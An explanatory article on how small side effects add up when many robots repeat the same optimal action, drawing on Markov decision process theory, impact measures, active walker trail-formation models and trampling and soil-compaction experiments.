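# Cumulative side effects of repeating the same optimal behavior

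## Background: optimal policies, side effects and repetition

Cumulative side effects are harms that build up when many machines, or many copies of one program, repeat an action that does almost nothing the first time. For example, a delivery robot's shortest route from a university kitchen to a dormitory might cross a lawn. The grass looks the same after one crossing, but 200 crossings along the same line wear a bare strip into it. Each crossing was optimal for a robot whose only objective was a quick delivery.

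The lawn is hypothetical, but fleets of the necessary size exist. Ohio State University relies on 125 delivery robots, which typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, or twelve per robot, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). If one delivery in fifteen took the same shortcut across a lawn, the fleet would make 200 crossings in two days, while a single robot would take 250 days.

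It is less certain that 200 crossings would bare the grass. The closest measurements come from people on foot. Cole (1993), in *Trampling Effects on Mountain Vegetation*, had walkers of about 70 kg tread marked lanes in 16 types of vegetation, and most types lost a good deal of their cover within 75 passes. The toughest type could absorb 25 to 30 times as much trampling as the weakest. A campus robot is lighter than a walker (one model weighs 80 pounds, or 36 kg, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune) and rolls instead of stepping, so the figure of 200 is only an illustration. There is little doubt that machines can wear out grass by repetition. Yarbo, a maker of lawn robots, warns its customers that repeated tight turns in one spot can gradually wear the grass down.

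### Why identical machines do the same thing

Researchers usually model a robot's choices as a Markov decision process. The state is everything the model includes about the present situation, such as the robot's position and its destination. An action is something the robot can do next. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. A designer who wants quick deliveries might subtract one point for every minute on the road. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward under the objective the robot was given. Even toy problems have an enormous number of possible policies. In *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth count about 10^60 policies for a robot that can move in four directions on a grid of 100 squares.

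Some policies choose partly at random, for example by crossing the lawn with a 70% chance on each trip. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. If the agent can observe the whole state, and there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Grand-Clément (2026) sets out this basic theorem in full in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

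Suppose the lawn route takes four minutes and the paved route takes six. A robot that flips a coin to choose between them takes five minutes on average. No mixture of the two routes averages less than four minutes, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

A real choice also affects what the agent can do later, so the proof has to bring in the future. Let $v(s)$ stand for the most reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onward. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

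$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Grand-Clément shows that exactly one set of values solves the equation. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses at $v$ shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size, so repeating the step makes every guess converge to the same answer. Given the solution $v$, an action's score in a state is the sum after the "max". A random choice earns a weighted average of the scores, so the action with the top score does at least as well. A policy that takes the top-scoring action in every state therefore earns $v$ from every starting point. Remembering the past does not help either, because the current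 state contains everything that affects what happens next and the same comparison holds whatever came before.

The theorem allows ties between actions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other does so with probability $1-p$. One action is strictly better unless $p$ is exactly one half, in which case any mixture of the two is optimal. Similarly, a robot with two equally short routes could alternate between them without changing its expected reward. But policy iteration, a standard method for computing an optimal policy, changes an action only when the change raises the expected reward, as *12.5 Decision Processes* explains. When two actions tie, it therefore keeps the one it already has, and every copy of the finished policy makes the same choice.

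The guarantee also weakens when an agent cannot see the whole state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) considers policies that react only to the current observation, and proves that some optimal policy of this kind is deterministic wherever the observation can come from only one state of the world. Where two places produce the same observation, a random choice may do better than any fixed one. Even a deterministic policy fixes only what the robot tries to do. In Poole and Mackworth's grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7, and a real robot's wheels can also slip.

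The theorem concerns a single decision-maker. Applying it to a fleet, meaning all the machines or model copies that run the same policy and all their runs over time, requires a short further inference. Copies of a deterministic policy pick the same action whenever they are in the same state, and which states count as the same depends on what the designer put into the model. If the model leaves out the condition of the grass, the robot on the 200th crossing is in the same state as the robot on the first, so it takes the same path. Adding the grass to the model would not by itself change the path, as long as the reward ignores the grass and the worn strip is no slower to drive on.

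People with the same destinations converge on the same routes. Discover's *A Better Way to Keep Us Off the Grass* describes how Klaus Humpert removed the informal footpaths on a university campus and regrew the grass, and pedestrians then wore new paths in almost exactly the same places. But people still follow different policies. Some keep to the pavement out of habit, others cut the corner early or late, and many will step around mud once they see it, so their wear spreads out. Identical machines can take exactly the same line within the route every time.

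### Side effects and the vase

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the objective did not account for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the only reward is for moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and too many other things to list. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

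Poole and Mackworth, in *13.10 Social Impact*, point out that if the designer tells a delivery robot to be as quick as possible, its optimal course of action may include spilling coffee or worse. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. Driving fast through the puddle is optimal if only travel time counts.

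A vase breaks in a single event, so the whole harm belongs to one action, while the harm to the lawn builds up over many. Most early thinking about side effects has examples like the vase in view. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency, but none describes how one occurrence adds to the next. Frequency is only how often a side effect occurs. They do warn that a design decision that looks innocuous in testing may have a significant impact once a system is widely used. But their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a person lying on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. That harm came from a situation the testers had not met, whereas the lawn is harmed by too many repetitions of a familiar one.

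The main general remedy is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world and is used as a penalty on its reward. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, breaks the problem into three parts: a default world for comparison (the baseline), a measure of which differences matter, and a model that predicts what the action will do. Each part is hard. Amodei and colleagues note that if the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent will resist every change, including natural changes and those that other people make. Using a future in which the agent stands still as the baseline avoids this, but standing still can do harm, for instance when a robot is holding something heavy.

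For repeated actions, choosing which differences matter may be the most troublesome of the three choices. *Low impact agency* observes that any action changes the world in an extremely large number of ways at the level of atoms. Nearly all of these changes are insignificant, so a useful measure has to ignore them. One bent blade of grass seems like a change it should ignore.

### How small effects add up

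Side effects accumulate in different ways depending on who repeats the action and when. A single agent can repeat it over time, like the lawn robot that always turns in the same corner. In principle this is the easiest case to handle, because one machine makes all the turns and could record them.

Several agents can also cause harm together by acting at the same time. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes robots that move large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot leaves room for people to pass, but several at once block the corridor. This harm doesn't depend on the robots' earlier actions and ends when they leave, so it would be visible from a view of the whole corridor but not from a record of each robot's past.

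The campus fleet combines the two, with many agents acting over a long time. Each robot may cross the lawn less than once a day, and at most moments no robot is on the grass, so the cause of the strip shows up only in a count of crossings by all the robots over all the days. Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that existing work on side effects had studied the actions of a single agent, and they listed groups of agents as an open question. The shelf-moving robots come from later work on that question, which deals with actions that agents take jointly.

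The total damage depends on the damage curve, which relates the number of repetitions at one place to the damage there. If damage is proportional, 200 passes do 200 times the harm of one. Saturating damage rises fast at first and then levels off, as when a strip is already bare and another crossing has almost no grass left to destroy. Accelerating damage rises faster with each repetition. This can happen on a slope where the plants have gone and each wheel loosens soil that the rain then carries off. Threshold damage stays near zero until a certain number of repetitions and then appears. The blocked corridor also has a threshold, but it depends on how many robots are present at once.

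Vegetation mostly follows the saturating pattern. In *Experimental trampling of vegetation. I. Relationship between trampling intensity and vegetation response*, Cole (1995) tested 18 vegetation types with up to 500 passes. A curve best described the loss of cover in most types, and a straight line in a few. The relationship was closer to a straight line in more resistant vegetation.

If damage saturates, the robot's first crossings of the lawn do the most harm, and they look harmless only because that harm is too small to notice. Even careful observers can miss changes of that size. In the 1993 experiments, Cole estimated plant cover by eye and recorded the nearest of 14 values, most of them ten percentage points apart, so rounding would usually have hidden a loss of half a point. With threshold damage, by contrast, the early crossings do no harm.

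Recovery between repetitions matters as much as the shape of the curve. Ecologists distinguish resistance, the ability of vegetation to withstand trampling, from resilience, its ability to grow back. In *Experimental trampling of vegetation. II*, Cole (1995) found that tolerance, the ability to come through the whole cycle of damage and regrowth, was more closely related to resilience than to resistance, except in low shrubs and other plants with buds above the ground. When recovery is possible, the rate of repetition matters as well as the total. Suppose the lawn can repair five crossings' worth of wear a day. One robot that crosses slightly less than once a day will never cause lasting wear. If a fleet follows the same policy, each crossing is the same, but 100 crossings a day add 95 crossings' worth of unrepaired wear daily, and the wear reaches the equivalent of 200 crossings on the third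 day.

A penalty computed for one agent and one action may miss harm that arises only from many actions combined. It can easily detect the broken vase by comparing the room with and without the robot's action. The same comparison for a single crossing gives two lawns that look alike. If damage is proportional to the number of crossings, a sensitive enough measure could still detect the small difference and penalize it 200 times. If damage appears only at a threshold, there is no difference to detect until the critical crossing, and then one robot receives the entire penalty for a strip that also took 199 earlier crossings to make.

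## Simulations of how trails form

The strip on the hypothetical lawn resembles the footpaths that people wear across parks. Since the 1990s, physicists have simulated how such paths form. In *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fußgängerströmen* (1995), Molnár described simulated pedestrians who start with a direct path between every pair of destinations and gradually replace these paths with a shorter network of shared trails. *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems* (Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, 1997) presented the active walker model, the version that later researchers tested and extended.

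Helbing, Molnár and Schweitzer's *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* defines an active walker as one that can leave marks in its surroundings and read the marks it finds, which then influence where it goes. A delivery robot that ignores the grass leaves marks but does not read them. The papers on trail formation are about people and animals, so applying their equations to machines is an inference.

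### The active walker model

The model assigns a number $G$ to every place $\mathbf{x}$ on the lawn at every time $t$. $G$ stands for how comfortable the place is to walk on, so long grass has a low value and a trodden trail has a high one. It changes according to the ground equation:

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=\frac{1}{T}\,(G_0-G)+I\left(1-\frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)\sum_{\alpha}\delta(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_\alpha)$$

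The term with $T$ represents regrowth, which pulls $G$ back toward $G_0$, the value for untouched ground. $T$ measures the durability of a trail. If everyone stops walking on the trail, 37% of its extra comfort remains after a time $T$, and 14% after $2T$.

The rest of the right-hand side represents wear. $\delta$ is a spike that is zero except where a walker $\alpha$ is standing, and $I$ is the strength of a footprint. The factor in brackets reduces the effect of a footprint as the ground approaches its maximum comfort $G_{\max}$. A footprint has its full effect on untouched ground ($G=0$), half on a half-formed trail, and none on a complete trail. Saturating wear is therefore an assumption of the model. With no regrowth, $n$ passes over a spot would give $G=G_{\max}(1-e^{-nI/G_{\max}})$, a curve much like the measured loss of plant cover under trampling.

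Walkers notice trails from a distance, so the model also needs a measure of how attractive the surrounding ground looks. Helbing and colleagues call it the trail potential:

$$V(\mathbf{x}_\alpha,t)=\int e^{-\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_\alpha\|/\sigma}\,G(\mathbf{x},t)\,d^2x$$

This adds up the comfort of all the ground, with less weight for places farther from the walker. The visibility range $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. If $\sigma$ is 10 meters, a patch of trail 10 meters away counts 37% as much as one underfoot, and a patch 30 meters away counts 5% as much.

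The walker then chooses a direction:

$$\mathbf{e}_\alpha=\frac{\mathbf{d}_\alpha-\mathbf{x}_\alpha+\nabla V}{\|\mathbf{d}_\alpha-\mathbf{x}_\alpha+\nabla V\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_\alpha-\mathbf{x}_\alpha$ is the arrow from the walker to the destination, and $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which the trail potential rises fastest. Dividing by the length leaves only a direction. A walker heading north with a trail to the east will therefore veer northeast, and will follow the trail more closely the more worn it is. The walker steps in the chosen direction at a preferred speed and leaves a footprint, and the calculation repeats.

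### Direct paths, minimal networks and compromises

Helbing and colleagues started their simulations with a blank, uniform lawn. Pedestrians entered at random times, each with an entry point and a destination, and at first walked straight from one to the other. Then they began to veer toward trails that others had made. Busy trails became more comfortable and drew more walkers, while rarely used ones grew over, so the trails merged into bundles. People with different destinations ended up sharing parts of the same path.

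The outcome depends only on where and how often people enter and leave, and on two combinations of the model's quantities. The simulations kept $\lambda=V^0T/\sigma$ constant, where $V^0$ is the average walking speed, and varied $\kappa=IT/\sigma^2$. A large $\kappa$ means that footprints are strong or fade slowly, relative to the area a walker can see.

For example, three destinations might lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 meters. When $\kappa$ is small, trails hardly influence anyone, and three direct paths form with a total length of 300 meters. When $\kappa$ is large, the trails approach the shortest network that connects all three points. In this triangle, that network is a star with three arms and a total length of 173 meters, but each trip is 115 meters instead of 100.

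At an intermediate $\kappa$, the bundling stops partway. In the simulation with three destinations, an island of untrodden ground remains in the middle, and the pattern resembles a trail system that walkers made on the university campus in Stuttgart. Helbing and colleagues conjectured that this is the shortest network possible without longer detours than people will accept.

*Active Walker Model for the Formation of Human and Animal Trail Systems*, a longer paper by Helbing, Schweitzer and colleagues from the same year, changes one detail by giving the arrow to the destination a fixed length of one, so that a distant goal pulls no harder than a near one. This changes the units, and $\kappa$ becomes $IT/\sigma$. The sequence from direct paths to a minimal network stays the same.

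### How traffic sets the state of the ground

The ground equation also shows what happens at a single spot. Suppose walkers pass over it at a steady average rate $r$. Over many passes the spikes average out to that rate, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=\frac{G_0-G}{T}+Ir\left(1-\frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

The spot stops changing when wear and regrowth balance. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for $G$ gives the steady state:

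$$G^*=\frac{G_0+IrT}{1+IrT/G_{\max}}$$

Helbing and colleagues derive the same expression for a whole trail system, with the density of walkers in place of the rate $r$. The important quantity is $IrT$, the strength of one footprint times the number of passes within one durability time. With $G_0=0$ and $G_{\max}=1$, the spot settles at 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, when $IrT$ is 0.1, and at 10/11, or 0.91, when $IrT$ is 10. The same footstep leaves the ground nearly untouched in light traffic but is part of a nearly complete trail when traffic is a hundred times heavier.

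In *Mountain trail formation and the active walker model*, Gilks and Hague (2008) estimated that a real trail takes several hundred footfalls on one spot to form and lasts for a few days. If it takes 300 footfalls and lasts three days, ten footfalls a day on the same spot give a value of 0.09, and 1,000 a day give 0.91. If regrowth took thirty days instead, 100 footfalls a day would be enough for 0.91. They gave these estimates only to explain why their simulation used smaller numbers, so the figures are not measurements of any particular lawn.

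The same formula gives the marginal effect of traffic, which is the difference one agent's action makes given what all the others do. With $G_0=0$ and $G_{\max}=1$, the slope of $G^*$ is $1/(1+IrT)^2$, which is 0.83 at the quiet spot and 0.0083 at the busy one. One more regular walker therefore changes the busy trail by only a hundredth as much as the quiet grass, so marginal effects are smallest where the ground is most worn.

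A busy trail also forms faster than it fades. The equation implies a spot approaches its steady state with a time constant of $T/(1+IrT/G_{\max})$. For $T$ of three days and $IrT$ of 10, this is about six and a half hours. Once the traffic stops, the time constant is the full three days. A fleet that takes a new route across a lawn could therefore wear a strip much faster than the lawn would recover.

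### Repetition with and without feedback

The steady-state calculation takes the rate $r$ as given and does not assume that walkers respond to the condition of the ground, so repetition alone produces the wear. The full model adds feedback in which worn ground attracts more traffic and so wears further.

The formula can be extended to include walkers' attraction to worn ground. Suppose ordinary traffic at a spot gives $IrT=0.1$, and the attraction increases traffic in proportion to wear, up to ten times the ordinary level when the spot is completely worn. Wear then settles at 0.24, compared with 0.09 without the attraction, and the spot receives about three times its ordinary traffic. The extra walkers are drawn from other parts of the lawn, which recover.

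Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which individuals influence one another by changing their surroundings. Ants do it with pheromones. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) points out that evaporating pheromone counteracts the reinforcement of ant trails, just as regrowing vegetation does for pedestrian trails. But ants and pedestrians produce different networks. The simulated ants of Helbing and colleagues find food by chance and make branching trails whose details depend on random events. The pedestrians know where they are going, so their trails are a compromise between direct paths and a minimal network.

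A robot that ignores the ground also has a known destination, but it corresponds to the model with $\nabla V$ removed. The ground equation still applies in full. Only repeated crossings wear down the lawn, and the steady state depends on how many robots cross each spot under the policy.

Feedback concentrates walkers who would otherwise spread out, but copies of a deterministic policy with the same start and destination follow the same line from the first day, so they wear down the lawn even without feedback. Without it, however, their routes do not merge. In the triangular example, robots serving all three pairs of destinations would keep to the three direct paths and wear 300 meters of lawn. Each path would carry a third of the traffic if trips were split equally among the pairs. Walkers on the minimal network would wear only 173 meters, but each arm would carry two thirds of the traffic.

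The two mechanisms can also combine. People may follow a strip that robots have made, even if the robots never respond to it. *Interrelationships and Trade-Offs between Urban Natural Space Use and Biodiversity* describes a vicious cycle in city green spaces, in which trampling thins the undergrowth, making the way through look clearer, so more visitors leave the trail. A fleet of robots could start such a cycle among people. The ground can also physically redirect a vehicle that has no sensor for it, as when grooves in a mine road catch the wheels of trucks.

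### Walkers who plan the whole route

Pedestrians in the active walker model have little foresight. At each step, they respond to the attraction of their destination and of the trails around them. Because robots usually plan a complete route, as do many people, Wallace and Berdahl (2026) replace attraction with route planning in *Trail systems self-organize through individual route optimization*. Each simulated walker computes the easiest path to its destination, where a unit of distance is harder to cover on untouched ground than on trail. They also note that attractions in different directions can cancel out in the active walker model, so that a walker between two trails ignores both.

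In their model every pass improves the ground by an amount $\tau_+$, and every patch loses $\tau_-$ in each time step until it is back to its original state. Setting creation equal to recovery gives the largest amount of trail that $W$ walkers can maintain, which Wallace and Berdahl call the trail budget:

$$\mathcal{L}^*=\frac{W\tau_+}{\tau_-}$$

With $\tau_+=0.04$ and $\tau_-=0.001$, ten walkers can maintain 400 squares of trail, or 1% of the larger grid. Similarly, summing the older model's ground equation over the whole lawn, with $G_0=0$ and no saturation, shows that the total amount of trail settles at $WIT$. In both models, doubling the number of walkers would double the amount of trail they could maintain.

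The models differ in how the ground recovers, which changes the effect of light traffic. Helbing and colleagues make regrowth proportional to the wear, so even rare visits leave a small lasting mark. Wallace and Berdahl subtract a fixed amount, like the earlier lawn that can repair five crossings a day, so only traffic above a critical rate leaves lasting wear. Both papers assume their recovery rule and do not fit it to measured regrowth.

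Route planning also leads to a prediction about angles. Suppose a destination lies a distance $h$ to the side of a straight trail, and a walker leaves the trail at an angle $\theta$. The stretch across untouched ground costs $C_{\text{ground}}\,h/\sin\theta$, and leaving early saves $C_{\text{trail}}\,h\cos\theta/\sin\theta$ of walking on the trail. The total is smallest when

$$\cos\theta=\frac{C_{\text{trail}}}{C_{\text{ground}}}$$

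Wallace and Berdahl cite an observation by Helbing that pedestrians make a shortcut when the paved route is at least 30% longer. This corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.3 between grass and pavement and an angle of about 40 degrees. If grass is no harder for a robot to cross than pavement, the ratio is 1, the angle is zero, and the robot's easiest route is a straight line, whether or not it follows a trail.

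Feedback can also make the outcome depend on chance. Wallace and Berdahl repeated simulations with the same settings and destinations, changing only where the walkers started. For some layouts, early differences led to several distinct, stable networks, some more efficient than others. For other layouts, every run ended in roughly the same network. A fleet that doesn't respond to changes in the ground lacks this sensitivity, because the policy and the map determine its routes.

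### Zigzag trails on mountains

The original rules gave the wrong result on steep slopes. Gilks and Hague photographed zigzag trails on inclines of about 1:8 and 1:2 in the English Lake District and tried to reproduce them. They simulated a slope 10 meters wide and 25 meters long, and did not let simulated walkers go too directly up or down, because a real walker might fall. Walkers whose preferred direction was forbidden took the nearest permitted one.

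This was not enough to produce zigzags. The simulated walkers changed direction every few steps, some at every step, and waddled down the hill. Gilks and Hague then made each new direction a weighted average of the recent direction and the one the original model would choose. Clear zigzags appeared once the recent direction had a weight of roughly one half, and the bends grew larger as the weight increased.

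Traffic in both directions also affected how the trails formed. Walkers who only descended left rather diffuse paths. When Gilks and Hague added climbers, who could take a steeper line, the climbers rounded off the corners and the trails became well defined. The simulated trails match the real ones only in general shape. Still, the simulations revealed a gap in the original model, and Gilks and Hague recommend that simulations of level ground also discourage sudden turns.

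### Tests against people and real paths

The original evidence for the model is mainly visual. Helbing and colleagues placed simulated networks beside photographs of trails on the campuses in Stuttgart and Brasilia and found them alike. The resemblance is good evidence that a few simple rules can produce such shapes without a planner or any agreement among the walkers. But the modelers chose $\kappa$ to get a realistic pattern, and they were still estimating typical values from videos of pedestrians when they published.

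A photograph also cannot show how much harm one pass does. In the steady state, $G^*$ depends on the product $IrT$, so strong footprints with little traffic look the same as weak footprints with heavy traffic. Separating the three quantities would require counting the walkers, then closing the trail and timing its recovery. A simulated trail system that resembles a real one does not identify the mechanism either. Wallace and Berdahl list models based on water flow, electric flow and slime mold, and observe that simple local rules often produce realistic trail systems.

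*Group path formation* (Goldstone, Jones and Roberts, 2006) describes an experiment in which groups of people travelled between destinations, and moving onto a place became easier the more often others had visited it. The paths bent away from straight lines toward the minimal network connecting the destinations, and people took different routes from A to B than from B to A. The active walker model accounted for many of these results and predicted roughly where people would step.

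Goldstone and Roberts (2006), in *Self-organized trail systems in groups of humans*, used a virtual environment of this kind and found that the model also explained how trails gradually merged. The model needed two corrections. Distances had to account for the virtual world's horizontal and vertical axes, and the difficulty of crossing the ground had to matter more as people approached their destination. The direction rule above already has some of this second effect, because the destination's pull weakens as the walker gets closer. These experiments are stronger evidence about behavior than the photographs are, but not about grass, because the experimenters decided how the virtual ground responded to each visit.

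Tests on real paths still concentrate on shape. In *Simple agents*, Ma, Brandt and colleagues (2024) compared a related model with desire paths in urban areas. They found that the walkers' field of view was between 90 and 120 degrees wide, and that its width affected the pattern more than how far the walkers could see. Wallace and Berdahl tested their prediction about angles only in simulations. In November 2026 they still expected quantitative data on real trail systems to become widely available "in the near future".

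### Walking comfort and ecological harm

Helbing and colleagues define $G$ as the comfort of walking and note that it can depend considerably on the weather, so even a perfectly accurate $G$ would not measure damage. A trail can be very comfortable and do little harm, or be so damaged that it is a muddy trench nobody wants to use.

The active walker model also assumes that each pass makes the ground better to travel on, which may not be true for vehicles. *Analyzing the Impacts of Off-Road Vehicle (ORV) Trails on Watershed Processes* used aerial photographs to map a trail in Alaska. In 1957 it was a fairly straight track, 1.2 times as long as the straight-line distance. By 1981 the network had grown to 3.3 times that distance and included a new set of routes higher up the slope, so the trails had spread out instead of bundling. If wheels churn soft ground into mud and drivers steer around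 it, the feedback is reversed, because drivers avoid worn ground and spread the damage to fresh ground. A robot that ignored the mud would stay on the same line for as long as it could drive there.

Concentrated wear can be better for the area as a whole. *Directing recreation pressure via pathways allows for coexistence of recreation and nature* found that on a beach where visitors had trodden their own pathways, plants established less well up to 20 meters from the paths, while on beaches without pathways the affected zone was 120 meters. *Human paths have positive impacts on plant richness and diversity* adds that path edges can provide habitat for particular plants and animals, although trampling also compacts soil and causes erosion. A high value of $G$ on one strip could therefore accompany less overall harm than a low value across the whole area. Calculating the harm from a fleet's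 route would require a damage curve measured on the plants and soil themselves.

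## Trampling and soil experiments: how damage rises with each pass

Ecologists measure a damage curve directly by marking out strips of vegetation, walking over each strip a set number of times, and recording how much survives. Scientists have studied trampling since at least the 1930s, but for decades each group used its own method, so the results were hard to compare. Cole and Bayfield published a standard protocol in 1993, and Cole's experiments on mountain vegetation follow it.

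### The standard experiment

For each type of vegetation, Cole laid out four sets of five lanes, each lane half a meter wide and one and a half meters long. One lane in every set was an untrampled control. The other four usually received 25, 75, 200 and 500 passes, in random order. A pass was a one-way walk at a natural gait. Cole estimated the share of ground covered by living plants before the trampling, two weeks after it and a year after it. The two-week delay made it easier to tell dead plants from damaged but living ones.

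Plant cover also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with trampling, so Cole corrected each result with the control lane:

$$\text{relative cover}=\frac{\text{surviving cover, trampled lane}}{\text{initial cover, trampled lane}}\times\frac{\text{initial cover, control}}{\text{surviving cover, control}}\times 100\%$$

Suppose cover on a trampled lane falls from 80% to 30%, while a dry spell reduces cover on the control lane from 80% to 72%. The trampled lane has kept 37.5% of its cover, but its relative cover is 42%, because relative cover adjusts for what the dry spell would have killed anyway. Like the baseline of an impact measure, the control lane shows what would have happened without the action.

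The protocol leaves open some details that affect the amount of damage. In *Recreational trampling experiments*, walkers in lug-soled boots destroyed significantly more plant cover than walkers in running shoes, although the difference was no longer significant after a year. Heavier walkers also did more damage than lighter ones. Because footwear can change the results, measurements from people in boots can only be a rough guide to the damage a wheeled robot would do.

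### Fragile ferns and resistant turf

The most fragile vegetation Cole tested was a ground cover of ferns (*Dryopteris campyloptera*) in the Great Smoky Mountains, which lost half its cover after 20 passes. The most resistant was a dense turf of the sedge *Carex nigricans* in the Cascade Mountains, which took 600 passes to lose half. After 75 passes, the ferns had 14% of their cover left and the sedge had lost none.

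The two types also differ in the shape of their damage curves. If every pass destroyed the same fraction of the remaining plants, cover would decline exponentially. Ferns that lose half their cover in 20 passes would then have 7% left after 75 passes, not far from the 14% Cole measured. Their damage clearly saturates, since the first 20 passes destroyed half the cover and all the passes after the 75th could destroy only the remaining 14%.

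The exponential assumption does not work for the sedge. If its cover fell exponentially and reached one half at 600 passes, 8% would be lost by 75 passes, and cover would average 76% over the range from 0 to 500 passes. *Experimental trampling of vegetation. II. Predictors of resistance and resilience* (Cole, 1995) reports an average of 85%, with substantial losses only on the lanes that received 500 passes. The sedge's curve therefore starts nearly flat and becomes steeper, which is closer to threshold damage.

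Plant form (shrub, grasslike plant or other herb) explained 59% of the variation in resistance between vegetation types. Tall, erect herbs suffered the most damage. Grasses and sedges that grow in tufts or mats suffered the least, and Cole mentions their use on lawns and football fields as a sign of their toughness. The hypothetical campus lawn is therefore probably at the resistant end of the range, and 200 crossings by a light robot might do little visible damage to it, though the same robot on the same schedule could ruin a bed of ferns within a few days.

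Measures of plant cover also miss some of the damage. In one of the most resistant vegetation types, an alpine turf in the Rocky Mountains, 75 passes reduced the number of species by 40%, because light trampling eliminated the herbs scattered among the tougher plants. These herbs made up so little of the vegetation that losing them barely changed the cover measures.

Cole also recorded when the lanes began to look like paths, because once people can see a path, more of them follow it and wear it further. A path appeared among the ferns after 25 passes. In the three most durable types, it appeared only on lanes with at least 500 passes. In most of the 16 types, fewer than 100 people following the same route would leave a path that others are likely to take.

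### Damage after a year of recovery

Cole's resilience index measures how much of the lost cover grows back within a year. If a type of vegetation averages 40% of its original cover after trampling and 70% a year later, it has regained 30 of the 60 points it lost, so its index is 50%. The actual values ranged from 98% for an alpine clover to −45% for a forest shrub, which kept losing cover for the rest of the year. A year after 500 passes, the clover had 96% of its original cover, while a low huckleberry shrub had 14%.

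The position of the buds from which a plant regrows explained 64% of the variation in resilience but only 5% in resistance. Shrubs with buds above the ground can withstand trampling fairly well, but they recover slowly once the buds are gone. Plants with buds at or below the surface can lose all their leaves and grow back.

Pescott and Stewart (2014), in *Assessing the impact of human trampling on vegetation*, confirmed the importance of bud position across several studies. Of the 304 relevant articles they found, only nine reported randomized experiments with usable data. These supplied 188 comparisons of plant cover just after trampling and at the end of a recovery period. Recovery depended on the type of plant, its initial resistance and the time allowed, while the number of passes had at most a weak effect. That result applies only to regrowth, because the published data did not allow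 them to compare initial losses in the same way. They also found fewer small studies with poor recovery than they would expect by chance, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published.

Recovery can change the shape of the damage curve. Two weeks after trampling, most of Cole's vegetation types had lost most of their cover on lanes with 100 to 200 passes, so there was little left for further passes to destroy. A year later, most types had recovered from several hundred passes but not from 500, so lasting damage seems to have a threshold somewhere between 200 and 500 passes.

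But in most of these experiments the trampling stops. *What role do dauciform roots play?* describes a recent alpine meadow experiment in which walkers made up to 500 passes in one day and then roped off the site. The researchers relied on Bayfield's earlier finding that spreading the same trampling over several sessions makes no significant difference. That may be true over a few weeks, but a fleet can return every day for years. Cole suspected that even the alpine plants that had recovered well would do badly after intense or prolonged trampling, and limited the conclusions to light, brief use.

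### Exceptions to the saturating curve

Ecologists who study recreation have long treated the saturating curve as a general rule, and many parks have based their management on it. If it holds, another thousand visitors will do little further damage to a trail that is already worn. Critics respond that the evidence for the rule comes mainly from measurements of plant cover on trampled plots, and that other kinds of harm follow different curves.

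Some damage occurs only past a threshold. Birds, for example, may tolerate a few visitors at a distance, then all take flight when more arrive or someone comes too close. Soil erosion can accelerate once feet have worn away the plants and dead leaves that protect the ground, so another thousand visitors could turn a worn trail into a gully. Bare rock may show no change at any level of use.

Some plants are also exceptions to the rule, such as the sedge, whose losses began late. Plants can suffer stress before they lose any leaves, so recording only plant cover may miss the earliest damage.

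A prediction of the harm from a repeated action has to specify the kind of harm. As people keep walking the same footpath, damage to the grass can level off while damage to the soil accelerates, and nearby birds may be disturbed only once traffic passes a threshold.

### Light robots on farm soil

Wheels compact soil, squeezing the pores that carry air and water. Compacted soil drains badly, erodes more easily and obstructs roots. Because heavy tractors cause much of this damage, engineers have proposed replacing them with fleets of lighter robots. But the robots are also narrower than large tractors, so they need more trips to cover the same field. Aarhus University's *Even self-driving field robots affect soil functions* explains that robots therefore drive over more of the field, and drive over a larger part of it repeatedly.

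Calleja-Huerta, Lamande and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of load and repeated wheeling from a lightweight autonomous field robot*, tested how much this repetition matters. They tested a commercial farm robot with no load and with a full sprayer, driving it ten times along the same track in each test. They measured the soil after the first, fifth and tenth passes. Without the sprayer, the robot weighed 3.4 tonnes, which is light for a farm machine but almost a hundred times the weight of a campus delivery robot.

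Different kinds of soil damage followed different curves under the same wheels. *Effects of load and repeated wheeling from lightweight autonomous field robots*, a conference abstract by Calleja Huerta, Lamandé and colleagues (2022) on experiments with this robot, reports that the ruts deepened by about the same amount with each pass. The volume of air-filled pores fell and then levelled off. With the unloaded robot, it dropped from 21% of the soil after the first pass to about 15% after the fifth, and was still about 15% after the tenth.

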